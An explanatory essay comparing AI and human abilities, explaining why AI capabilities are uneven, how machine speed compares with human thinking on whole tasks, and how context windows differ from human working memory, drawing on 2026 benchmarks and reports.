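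In a later stage, the model practises tasks with checkable answers. It attempts each problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training makes the successful ways of working more likely. The program can compare an answer with the correct one, or run a piece of code to see if it works, millions of times without human help. It is much harder to write a program to judge whether a chart is clear or a research question is worth a year's work. People can grade such work, but slowly. Using another model is faster, but it makes mistakes that the model in training may learn to exploit.

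Programming contests suit this kind of training well. At the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals, one of the hardest of these contests, OpenAI's model solved all five algorithm problems, while no human solved more than three.

We can therefore predict a lot about a model's strengths by asking whether people have written much about a task and whether a computer can mark it. Both are largely true of research mathematics. But computers are unreliable at marking decisions about which findings in a long report matter most, and people rarely write down how they make those decisions. Some weaknesses don't fit this pattern. Models are bad at counting steaming mugs, for example, even though a computer could easily mark the answer. Developers could presumably train models to do this, and may not have bothered.

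### Moravec's flooded landscape

Hans Moravec described a similar pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it is fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills at seeing and moving. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

A task can feel easy without being simple, which resolves Moravec's paradox. Moravec explained that picking up an egg feels easy because large parts of the brain, which evolution has been improving for a very long time, control the movement without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are still bad at it. A machine therefore needs far less computing power to match us at arithmetic than at handling eggs.

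Ten years later, Moravec illustrated this with an imagined landscape in which height represents how good people are at each task. Arithmetic and memorising facts are in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems are in the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the peaks. Improving computers are like a flood rising over this landscape. The flood had covered the lowlands decades earlier and was reaching the foothills, and he expected it to cover the peaks by about 2050.

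Human level in this picture is the land itself, which is uneven, so the water doesn't reach it all at once. The picture has held up fairly well. Chess and theorem proving are now under water, while robots are still clumsier than children with unfamiliar objects. Moravec was less accurate about social skills. He put dealing with people among the peaks, but language models can hold a fluent conversation, at least in writing. He judged a skill's difficulty by how long it had been evolving, and didn't foresee that machines could take a shortcut by learning from billions of written conversations.

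The paradox is also easy to exaggerate, because we notice the tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, which surprise us. We rarely remark that people and machines can both add two and three, or that both are bad at predicting share prices. So it is a mistake to expect machines to be bad at something merely because people find it easy.

### Winning with different skills

A machine can also beat people at a task without having all the skills they use for it, by substituting something else. A chess grandmaster looks at a few promising moves, which years of experience make easy to recognise. Deep Blue instead examined hundreds of millions of positions. Garry Kasparov probably understood any single position better than Deep Blue did, but the machine's search made up for this.

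Poker is a clearer example, because experts had named the skill they thought a program would need. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes a 2002 program that assumed its opponents always played perfectly. A strong player, Gautam Rao, beat it by exploiting its inability to learn his habits. Its developers concluded that modelling one's opponents would "almost certainly be necessary" to surpass all human players. Polaris, a program without full opponent modelling, narrowly lost to two professionals in 2007 but beat a professional team in 2008. In 2015, Cepheus became practically unbeatable at limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes.

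Cepheus plays a fixed strategy without modelling its opponents. During training, it went through the game repeatedly, calculating how much better each alternative action would have done and moving towards the best ones. No opponent can profitably exploit the resulting strategy in the long run. The equivalent in rock, paper, scissors is to choose at random with equal chances, which no opponent can beat on average, however perceptive they are.

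A program can be unbeatable at a game and still lack a skill that is useful in it, such as exploiting a particular opponent's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, no one can beat a player who chooses at random over the long run, but that player wins nothing extra from someone who always plays rock. Weak poker players do lose to the program Cepheus, because they make mistakes, but a professional who studies a particular beginner may be able to win more from that person than Cepheus would.

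Sometimes the missing skill leaves a weakness that even amateurs can exploit. In 2023, the amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games of Go against KataGo, a program much stronger than any human. Researchers had found the weakness he used by training another program to beat KataGo. Pelrine slowly surrounded one of KataGo's groups with a large loop of stones while also playing elsewhere on the board, and KataGo didn't respond until it was too late. A much weaker human player would have seen the danger. Before this, most people would have assumed that any player good enough to be the best in the world would be able to notice such a loop.

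A person and a machine with the same score may make different mistakes. In February 2015, a Microsoft program had almost the same error rate on ImageNet pictures as a trained person. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, the person's mistakes mostly came from confusing similar things, such as breeds of dog, or not knowing that a category existed, while the program had trouble with pictures that required an understanding of context.

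An AI can sometimes substitute one ability for another, so it's risky to assume that it can't do a job until it has every skill people use for it. Good scientists, for example, have a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. An AI without that sense might get equally far by trying every promising idea at once, provided it could tell afterwards which had worked.

### Ten abilities, one year apart

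A simple example shows what different rates of progress do to the idea of human-level AI. Suppose a system has ten abilities, each of which improves by one unit a year. The first reaches human level in year 1, the second in year 2, and so on until the tenth in year 10. If we count human level as zero, ability $i$ in year $t$ is at

$$L_i(t) = t - i$$

| Year | Abilities at or above human level | Weakest ability | Average | Strongest ability |
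|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −9 | −4.5 | 0 |
| 5.5 | 5 | −4.5 | 0 | +4.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | +4.5 | +9 |

When the tenth ability reaches human level, the other nine are ahead by one to nine units, so the system leads by 4.5 units on average. It is never equal to a person at everything. Its average matches a person's halfway through year 5, but at that moment five abilities are above human level and five are below.

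More generally, with $n$ abilities that each gain $g$ units a year and reach human level $d$ years apart, the average lead when the last one arrives is

$$\frac{g\,d\,(n-1)}{2}$$

The lead is zero only if $d$ is zero, which means that every ability reaches human level on the same day.

The example assumes that every ability keeps improving steadily past human level, but some abilities have a ceiling. In noughts and crosses, for example, a player can't improve on perfect play. If each ability stopped two units above human level, the average lead in year 10 would be 1.7 units instead of 4.5. If each stopped exactly at human level, the system would equal a person in year 10 and stay there. Developers could try to stop each ability at that level, but they have little reason to stop improving a model's programming ability once it matches a person's.

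Faster progress would shorten the period of mixed abilities but leave the system just as far from equality with people. If every ability gained two units a year instead of one, starting from the same levels, the abilities would reach human level half a year apart, and the average lead would still be 4.5 units when the last one reached it.

The example also assumes that a weakness in one ability doesn't hold back the others. If the tenth ability were planning, say, which many tasks require, the other nine might improve slowly until planning improved and then jump ahead. Training can also make a model worse at something it used to do well, so an ability could fall back below human level. But even if all the abilities improved for the same reason, they wouldn't necessarily reach human level together. In the example, all ten already rise at the same rate, and they never match a person's all at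 once because they start at different distances below human level.

Computers overtook people at different tasks much more than a year apart. They did so at arithmetic around the middle of the twentieth century, at chess in about 2006 and at Go in 2017. These were different programs, but a language model that can use a calculator and a chess program can also beat people at arithmetic and chess.

### Scoring AI against a well-educated adult

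In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the gap one ability at a time. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose the abilities using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on how scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

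Hendrycks and colleagues use ten areas, each worth 10 percent of the total:

| Area | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a passage, writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Working out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
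| Working memory | Updating a list of digits in one's head | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering recent experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Noticing what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Recognising speech and rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
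| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The test is a long list of tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as saying whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Anyone can check by hand whether a model can do them, using the best tests available at the time. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the scores for those two models are now mainly a record of how uneven models were in 2025.

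A model can score at most 10 in each area, however far it surpasses people. GPT-5 knew about many more subjects than any well-educated adult, but this couldn't make up for its zero on memory storage. The total measures how much of human ability a model has, so a model that scores 57 could still be more useful than most people for many purposes.

A score of 100 is also more than many people would get, because it requires every ability on the list. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standard to reflect what well-educated people can usually do, not everything that all of them can do together, but even a well-educated person can lack one of these abilities. A blind professor, for example, would lose points for visual processing, yet nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence.

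Another reason to be careful with the score is that a machine can use its strengths to make up for its weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues test narrow abilities separately because a model might otherwise pass a general test this way. Separate tests make sense if the aim is to find out whether a machine's mind has the same range as ours. But a machine that compensated well enough could do a person's job with a score far below 100. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and say their score doesn't directly predict automation.

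In 2025, a reader commenting on the post by Hong and colleagues pointed out that GPT-5 completed only 1.7 percent of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test of 240 real freelance jobs. Each project needs many abilities at once, so a serious weakness in one can ruin the result.

### Uneven results at work

More recent tests on real work show the same unevenness in stronger models. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Hong and colleagues found that the models did better when a task was clearly defined, as in coding and data analysis, and worse when it called for judgement or for picking up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one. Models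 could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

No model met the standard for employees in the November round, but Hong found large differences between models that look equal on other tests. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average and Claude Fable 5.2 met 82 percent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index. Two Claude models were as good as a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

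The models also preferred their own work to better work by people. This matters because trying many ideas can replace good judgement only if something can pick out the best result. A computer can easily check a mathematical proof, so a model can discard a hundred failures and keep the one success. A model that can't tell a good research article from a mediocre one gains much less from writing a hundred.

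OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how well AI agents do the work of the company's own researchers. An agent here is a model that carries out a task on a computer over many steps. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which are OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finish a task without human help:

| Kind of task | Period | Success rate |
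|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| | October 2026 | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| | October 2026 | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

The kind of task seems to matter more than its length. In October, agents did 11 percentage points worse on the longer tasks than on the shorter ones, but the gap between watching training runs and writing code for running models was 54 points. A single success rate for "AI research" would hide these differences between tasks. The agents' poor results at writing this code are also surprising, since programming is supposed to be one of their strengths.

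These figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to give the agents, as well as on the agents' ability. If researchers delegate only routine monitoring but include difficult coding tasks, the gap between the two will look larger than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that the improvement since March may also partly reflect researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop", weaknesses that success rates don't measure. When the researchers discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited them to people. An earlier OpenAI report, described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, found that high-level planning was only a small part of what agents did. Yet in a survey of 101 people, the typical respondent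 would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months. Agents with uneven abilities can be extremely valuable when people make up for their weaknesses.

### When the test causes the weakness

Some apparent weaknesses come from the way people test a model. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics, and had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official set-up didn't keep the model's earlier reasoning as the game went on, which would make a person do badly too.

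The score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that keeps the model's reasoning and one that condenses it when it gets too long. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first.

A model's maker has an interest in blaming the test, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since found a similar effect. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's score rose by 37 points when ARC Prize replaced its standard set-up with one adapted to OpenAI's system. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the latest results, from December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with an adapted set-up. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56 percent.

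So the best models can now work out the rules of these unfamiliar games, which was one of the clearest gaps between AI and people when the benchmark appeared in March. They still need a special set-up, which is a limitation for anyone who can't provide one, but this is probably much easier to fix than being unable to solve the puzzles.

### Whether broader training evens the profile out

Perhaps uneven abilities are only a temporary result of narrow training. Developers find a weakness, train the model on it, and the weakness disappears. If they keep doing this, AI's abilities might become as balanced as a person's.

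There is good evidence that AI's weaknesses can disappear quickly. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of their games at the basic difficulty. Faisal notes that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, rose from 24 to 91 percent in a year. Even research judgement may be improving. OpenAI's researchers said their coding agent helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of them had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

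However, an AI's abilities stay uneven if its strengths keep growing while its weaknesses are removed. GPT-4 scored zero in four of the ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues tested, and GPT-5 in only one. But the gap between the best and worst areas grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation of the scores rose from 2.7 to 3.1. The true spread probably grew more, because scores are capped at 10.

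Progress on real work has also been uneven. Anthropic's Fable models went from meeting 65 percent of Epoch's requirements in October to 82 percent in November, while OpenAI's Astra models stayed at 65 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, only Anthropic reduced its models' weaknesses at this kind of work. The Astra models are very strong at mathematics, although the size of their lead is uncertain. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI's announcement listed three different scores for Claude Fable 5.1 on the same mathematics test within about a day (87.8, 78 and 83 percent), against 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

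Developers may also find the remaining weaknesses harder to remove. They can train a model on millions of games of Slay the Spire because the game shows whether the model won, but they have no such signal for whether a website about poetry is joyless. In Mollick's view, the gaps in Claude Fable 5.2 are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. A weakness that is hard to describe is also hard to turn into a training task.

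AI is already far ahead of people in arithmetic, chess and breadth of knowledge, and nobody plans to make it worse at them. If broader training removed all its weaknesses, AI would therefore surpass people overall rather than match them. If its other abilities catch up with its strongest ones, it will be well above human level in all of them.

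## Speed differences between machines and brains

An AI with exactly the same abilities as a person still wouldn't match that person if it worked at a different speed. Machines are generally faster, but how much faster depends on what we measure. Hardware comparisons give speedups in the millions, but a machine may be only several times as fast as a person on whole tasks.

### From clock ticks to finished work

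Neurons, the brain's signalling cells, communicate by electrical pulses. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a passage from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, puts their maximum rate at about 200 pulses a second. A modern microprocessor's clock ticks about 2 billion times a second, ten million times as often. Pulses travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second at most, while optical signals between processors can travel at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times as fast.

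A clock tick and a neuron's pulse don't do the same amount of work, so the ten-million-fold ratio between their rates doesn't measure how much faster than us a machine could think. The ratio also depends on which pulse rate we choose. Zheng and Meister (2024) note in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that neurons in the cortex typically fire only a few times a second. Using that rate would raise the ratio to several hundred million without making any computer faster.

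The brain makes up for its slow neurons by using nearly 100 billion of them at once. Bostrom points out that anything it does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps. Recognising a friend's face must therefore take few steps, each involving many neurons. A computer may need millions of clock cycles for the same task, so its clock rate alone doesn't determine how long the task takes.

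"Speed" can also mean delay (how long a response takes to begin), throughput (how much work a whole system does per second) or the time it takes to finish a task. A data centre that generates 100 words a second for each of 10,000 users has a throughput of a million words a second, but each user still gets only 100. A model that starts replying within half a second may still need an hour to finish a task.

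Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Large commercial models have commonly produced around 100 tokens, or about 75 words, a second for each user, and specialised chips can run some models more than ten times as fast. An advanced typist, by Zheng and Meister's figures, types 120 words a minute, or two a second. A model writing 75 words a second is therefore about 40 times as fast as the typist, rather than ten million times.

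The lead shrinks this much because the machine takes far more steps per word than the brain does. A neuron can fire at most 100 times in the half-second a typist needs for a word. A chip whose clock ticks 2 billion times per second ticks about 27 million times for each word the model writes. Every token requires calculations with billions of numbers, and the model normally has to finish one token before starting the next.

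Zheng and Meister compare human activities by how much information a person handles per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, so someone who types two five-letter words a second works at 10 bits a second. The rate is similar in other activities, at about 12 for a champion memorising a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded, 18 for memorising a pack of cards, and 10 for playing StarCraft at a high level. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second, or roughly 340 to 540 words a minute. All these rates are far below the 1.6 billion bits a second that the colour-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit.

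By the same count, a model that writes 75 words a second works at 375 bits a second. However, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this measure counts only differences that change the result, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. A word in a treaty would count for about five bits even if a diplomat spent a week thinking about it. A photocopier would score much higher than both the typist and the model. We can use the measure to compare how quickly people and machines act, but not how much thought goes into each action.

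On whole tasks, the machine's lead is smaller still. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, hired skilled professionals to attempt most of the software tasks it gives AI agents. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and have less to look up. The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' speed advantage, because it leaves out the tasks they fail and because the professionals were new to each project and so probably took longer than someone who knew it well.

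| What we compare | Person | Machine | Machine's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | At most 200 pulses | 2 billion clock ticks | 10 million times |
| Signal speed | At most 120 m/s | Up to 300 million m/s | 2.5 million times |
| Writing | 2 words a second | About 75 words a second | About 40 times |
| Finishing a software task | Varies | Varies | Several times |

### Running the same mind faster

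AISafety.info's *Human-level is not the limit* points out that a computer could do the same computation as a brain in a millionth of the time, but only with a million times the computing power. Finishing a computation of $N$ operations in $T$ seconds takes $N/T$ operations per second, so dividing $T$ by a million multiplies the required rate by a million.

Suppose imitating a brain takes $10^{15}$ operations a second, which is within the very wide range of published estimates and is roughly what one high-end AI chip can do. Running that brain a million times faster would take a million such chips. A given amount of thinking would still take the same total number of operations, so the owner would need the chips for only a millionth of the time, but would still have to obtain them all. The same chips could instead run a million copies at ordinary speed.

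The speed of light also limits how fast one mind spread over a million chips can run, because signals take longer to cross a larger machine. Bostrom imagines a system in which a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A brain that meets this condition can be at most about 60 centimetres across, whereas an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. But that machine would only run at the pace of a brain. If it ran a million times faster, the signal would have 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for the round trip, and light travels only 3 metres in that time. The machine could then be no more than 1.5 metres across, which is far too small for a million of today's chips. It could be larger only if its distant parts rarely needed to communicate.

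### Whether a faster mind is a better one

Bostrom calls a mind that is like ours but much faster a speed superintelligence. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* sets out the two other forms Bostrom describes: a collective superintelligence, which consists of many smaller intellects that together outperform any existing system, and a quality superintelligence, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates that a copy of a human mind running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed of a brain, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in a working day.

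The writer Vernor Vinge raised an objection to this idea in 1993, when he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't, because a dog that thought a million times as fast would do centuries of thinking in a day but still wouldn't think about algebra.

To state the objection more exactly, let $q(t)$ be the quality of a mind's work on a problem after thinking for time $t$. If the mind runs $s$ times as fast, the quality after the same time is $q(st)$. The faster mind reaches each level of quality sooner, but if $q$ has a ceiling, it is the same at both speeds. For example, a dog's ceiling at algebra is zero, so speeding up its brain would not enable it to do algebra.

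Extra speed could take a mind as good as a capable scientist's much further than it could take a dog's. No physicist in 1900 could have explained what makes the sun shine by thinking about it for an afternoon, but physicists managed it within forty years, with brains of the same design. The dog example is therefore a good argument against the view that speed is enough by itself, but a weak answer to worries about a machine that already thinks as well as a good scientist.

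Extra thinking time is also a poor substitute for experience. Sotala describes research on how experts make decisions. An experienced firefighter recognises a type of fire and often knows at once what to do. A novice has to reason it out, and often does badly because novices don't know which details matter. A novice who thought faster would still lack that knowledge, and would make the same bad decision in less time.

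### How models exchange speed for quality

Current language models can get better answers by taking longer. A reasoning model writes out its working, sometimes at great length, before it replies. It does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, so it can do more on a hard problem by writing more tokens. It can also keep intermediate results in the text, check them, and start again if it finds a mistake. At 100 tokens a second, 60,000 tokens of working take ten minutes.

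Testing a model without its written working, or "chain of thought", shows how much that working helps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that without it, GPT-6 Astra succeeded about half the time on tasks that take people somewhere around 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because most of the tasks were too easy for the model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that with written working and tools, the best public models succeed half the time on tasks that take people up to 27 hours. The two sets of tasks differ, so we can't simply divide one figure by the other, but such a large gap would be hard to explain if the extra working didn't help a great deal.

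Models are also getting better at answering without writing out their working. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers who tested GPT-6 Astra had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes on this measure by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra has probably already reached 30 minutes.

More time helps a model only if the model can use it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that since early 2026, the errors OpenAI's models make in predicting a fixed sample of the company's own code have fallen four to ten times as fast as before, yet overall indices of ability show no matching jump. As a possible explanation, researchers at METR suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional tokens, and that this skill can raise test scores even when prediction hardly improves.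 This fits a report by Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, that large-scale training by trial and error made models much more capable but barely changed how well they predict text.

A machine can match humans in speed or quality without matching them in both, because the two are partly interchangeable. Suppose a model takes five minutes to write a report that is as good as what a professional writes in eight hours. It matches the professional in quality but is about a hundred times as fast. If it works for the full eight hours, it may write a much better report, and then it matches the professional in speed but not in quality. The two would be equal at every time limit only if they started at the same level and improved at the same rate, which is very unlikely.

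### How the deadline decides who is ahead

METR showed in November 2024 that whether AI agents or human experts perform better can depend on the time allowed. Its benchmark RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems, such as making a piece of code run as fast as possible. About 60 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With a total of two hours, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agents.

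METR let both the AI agents and the human experts divide their total time into separate attempts and counted only the best one. The experts' 32-hour score is therefore the best of four eight-hour attempts by different people, and one person working for 32 hours might have done better or worse. The agents could write and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, which explains their early lead, but they gained less from having more time. So in 2024, AI was the better choice for solving such a problem in two hours, but people were better if four working days were available.

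By November 2026, people had lost much of this advantage on similar work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR has tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR has added newer and longer tasks since 2024, so we can't infer from this finding the point at which one side would now overtake the other on RE-Bench itself.

People still do better at some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year ago.

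Another way to compare two systems is to measure how long each takes to reach the same quality of result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 as an assistant. After about 4.4 hours, the people with Fable 5 had done as well as the others did in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. This figure counts only active working time, so the total time may have fallen by less if people also had to wait for their programs to run.

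### What faster thinking leaves unchanged

If thinking is only part of a job, a much faster thinker may finish the whole job only a little sooner. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a fraction $p$ of a job becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the speed of the whole job rises by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and an AI can do 80 of those hours' work 100 times as fast. The 80 hours shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 20.8 hours and is 4.8 times as fast as before. Even an infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times as fast. Halving the remaining 20 hours would help far more, because the project would then take 10.8 hours and be 9.3 times as fast.

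This limit affects how quickly AI can speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of research at Anthropic. METR estimates that since October 2025 the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also estimates that AI's own contribution probably accounts for most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

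A doubling in speed doesn't by itself show how far off the limit is. It could happen if AI can't speed up 10 percent of the research, which would limit the overall speedup to ten times, or if AI can't speed up 45 percent, which would limit it to 2.2 times. METR had other evidence for its conclusion, but outsiders can't check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

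Faster thinking often can't shorten physical experiments. A medical trial that follows patients for two years takes two years, however quickly someone analyses the results. Sotala notes that for many kinds of forecast, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements, and a fast thinker still has to wait for those. Learning from experience can be slow for the same reason. Weather forecasters become skilled partly because they soon find out whether they were right. A forecaster who thought a million times as fast as a person would have to wait what felt like 2,700 years to find out whether it rained the next day.

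Waiting for people also limits how much time AI's speed saves. An AI may draft a contract in a minute, but the other side's lawyer might not read it for days. Companies can remove some of these delays by letting AI make more decisions, but then they have to accept its mistakes or find a quicker way to catch them.

Amdahl's law assumes that the parts of a job stay the same, but a faster thinker may be able to change them. It could plan experiments so well that fewer are needed, run many at once, or replace some with calculation. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can often predict a protein's shape in minutes, where laboratory work might take months or years. But it learned to do this from many thousands of protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades working out by experiment.

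## Memory, learning from experience and copying

A new employee usually becomes much more useful over the first year, by learning how the company works and which mistakes to avoid. A language model in the same job may be better than the employee on the first morning, but a year later it will have learned nothing from its work unless it has kept notes. However, the company can make thousands of copies of the model.

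### Four chunks and a million tokens

Working memory is what a person can keep in mind at once, such as a phone number between hearing it and dialling it. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller suggested a limit of about seven items. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) argues that Miller meant this only as a rough estimate, and that the real limit averages about four chunks. A chunk is a group of items that someone already knows as a unit. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example 911 007 101 123, which is twelve digits but only four chunks for anyone who recognises each group.

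Experimenters can measure the limit only if they stop people from forming new chunks or silently repeating the list. When an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* prevented silent repetition, people recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a pair of words learned beforehand. The number also varies with the material. In the experiments that *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reviews, people could hold about eight digits, six words or four to five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes.

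A language model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, or nearly 800,000 words, for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a million tokens for that model. A token in the window is a piece of text that the model can look up, whereas a chunk in human working memory is something a person is thinking about, and it may stand for a great deal of knowledge. Dividing a million tokens by four chunks therefore doesn't show that these models have 250,000 times as much working memory as we do.

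The context window is more like the papers on someone's desk than like working memory. A lawyer can find any clause in a contract on the desk while keeping only a few clauses in mind. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, many current theories treat working memory as the part of long-term memory that attention keeps active, rather than as a separate store.

The limit on working memory may be on how many connections we can keep track of. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested people on randomly chosen words from lists of different lengths. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen, but had lost track of where each one was. To compare a model's working memory with a person's, we would need to know how many facts in its context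 window it can correctly relate to each other, and we can't infer that from the window's size.

### What models can do with a long text

The best models are now very good at finding things in a long text. In one test, eight identical requests are hidden in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the fifth. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 percent on conversations of about 500,000 to a million tokens, compared with 73.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. No person could do this from memory. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER, the standard benchmark for long texts, as largely too easy for leading models.

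Models have more trouble when they have to combine information from many places. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models on texts of up to 512,000 tokens. Some tasks required them to keep track of things that change, and others to learn a pattern from the text. Models got worse at both as the text grew, and some that looked equally good at recalling facts performed differently on these tasks. The extra training that improves a model's reasoning often made it worse at them. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models do quite well on texts of 128,000 tokens or more, but that performance "uniformly crashes" when the questions become harder.

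A model may also accept far more text than it can use. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on texts from 8,000 to a million tokens. Up to 128,000 tokens, most lost a similar number of points each time the length doubled. Beyond that, some lost another 5 to 15 points by a million tokens, while others dropped sharply. GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 points at 128,000 tokens to 7.0 at 256,000.

Models can become less accurate on longer texts even when those texts would fill only a small part of the context window. *General Decision Models* (2026) studied Jev, a model that chooses between given options instead of writing freely. On one benchmark, its accuracy fell from 93.5 percent on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5 percent on texts of around 20,000. Jev and two ordinary language models made least use of evidence near the middle of a text. People recalling a list of words similarly do best on the beginning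 and the end.

These tests of harder skills didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better. A person who read 800,000 words once, without taking notes, would also do badly on most of these tests. People cope with that much material by studying it for weeks and keeping what matters in long-term memory.

### How much a person remembers

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people store in a lifetime. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains his method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took a test, often with multiple-choice questions so that even a vague memory would count. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, to allow for lucky guesses. Landauer converted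 the difference in scores into bits and divided by the time spent studying. He found a rate close to two bits a second for every kind of material.

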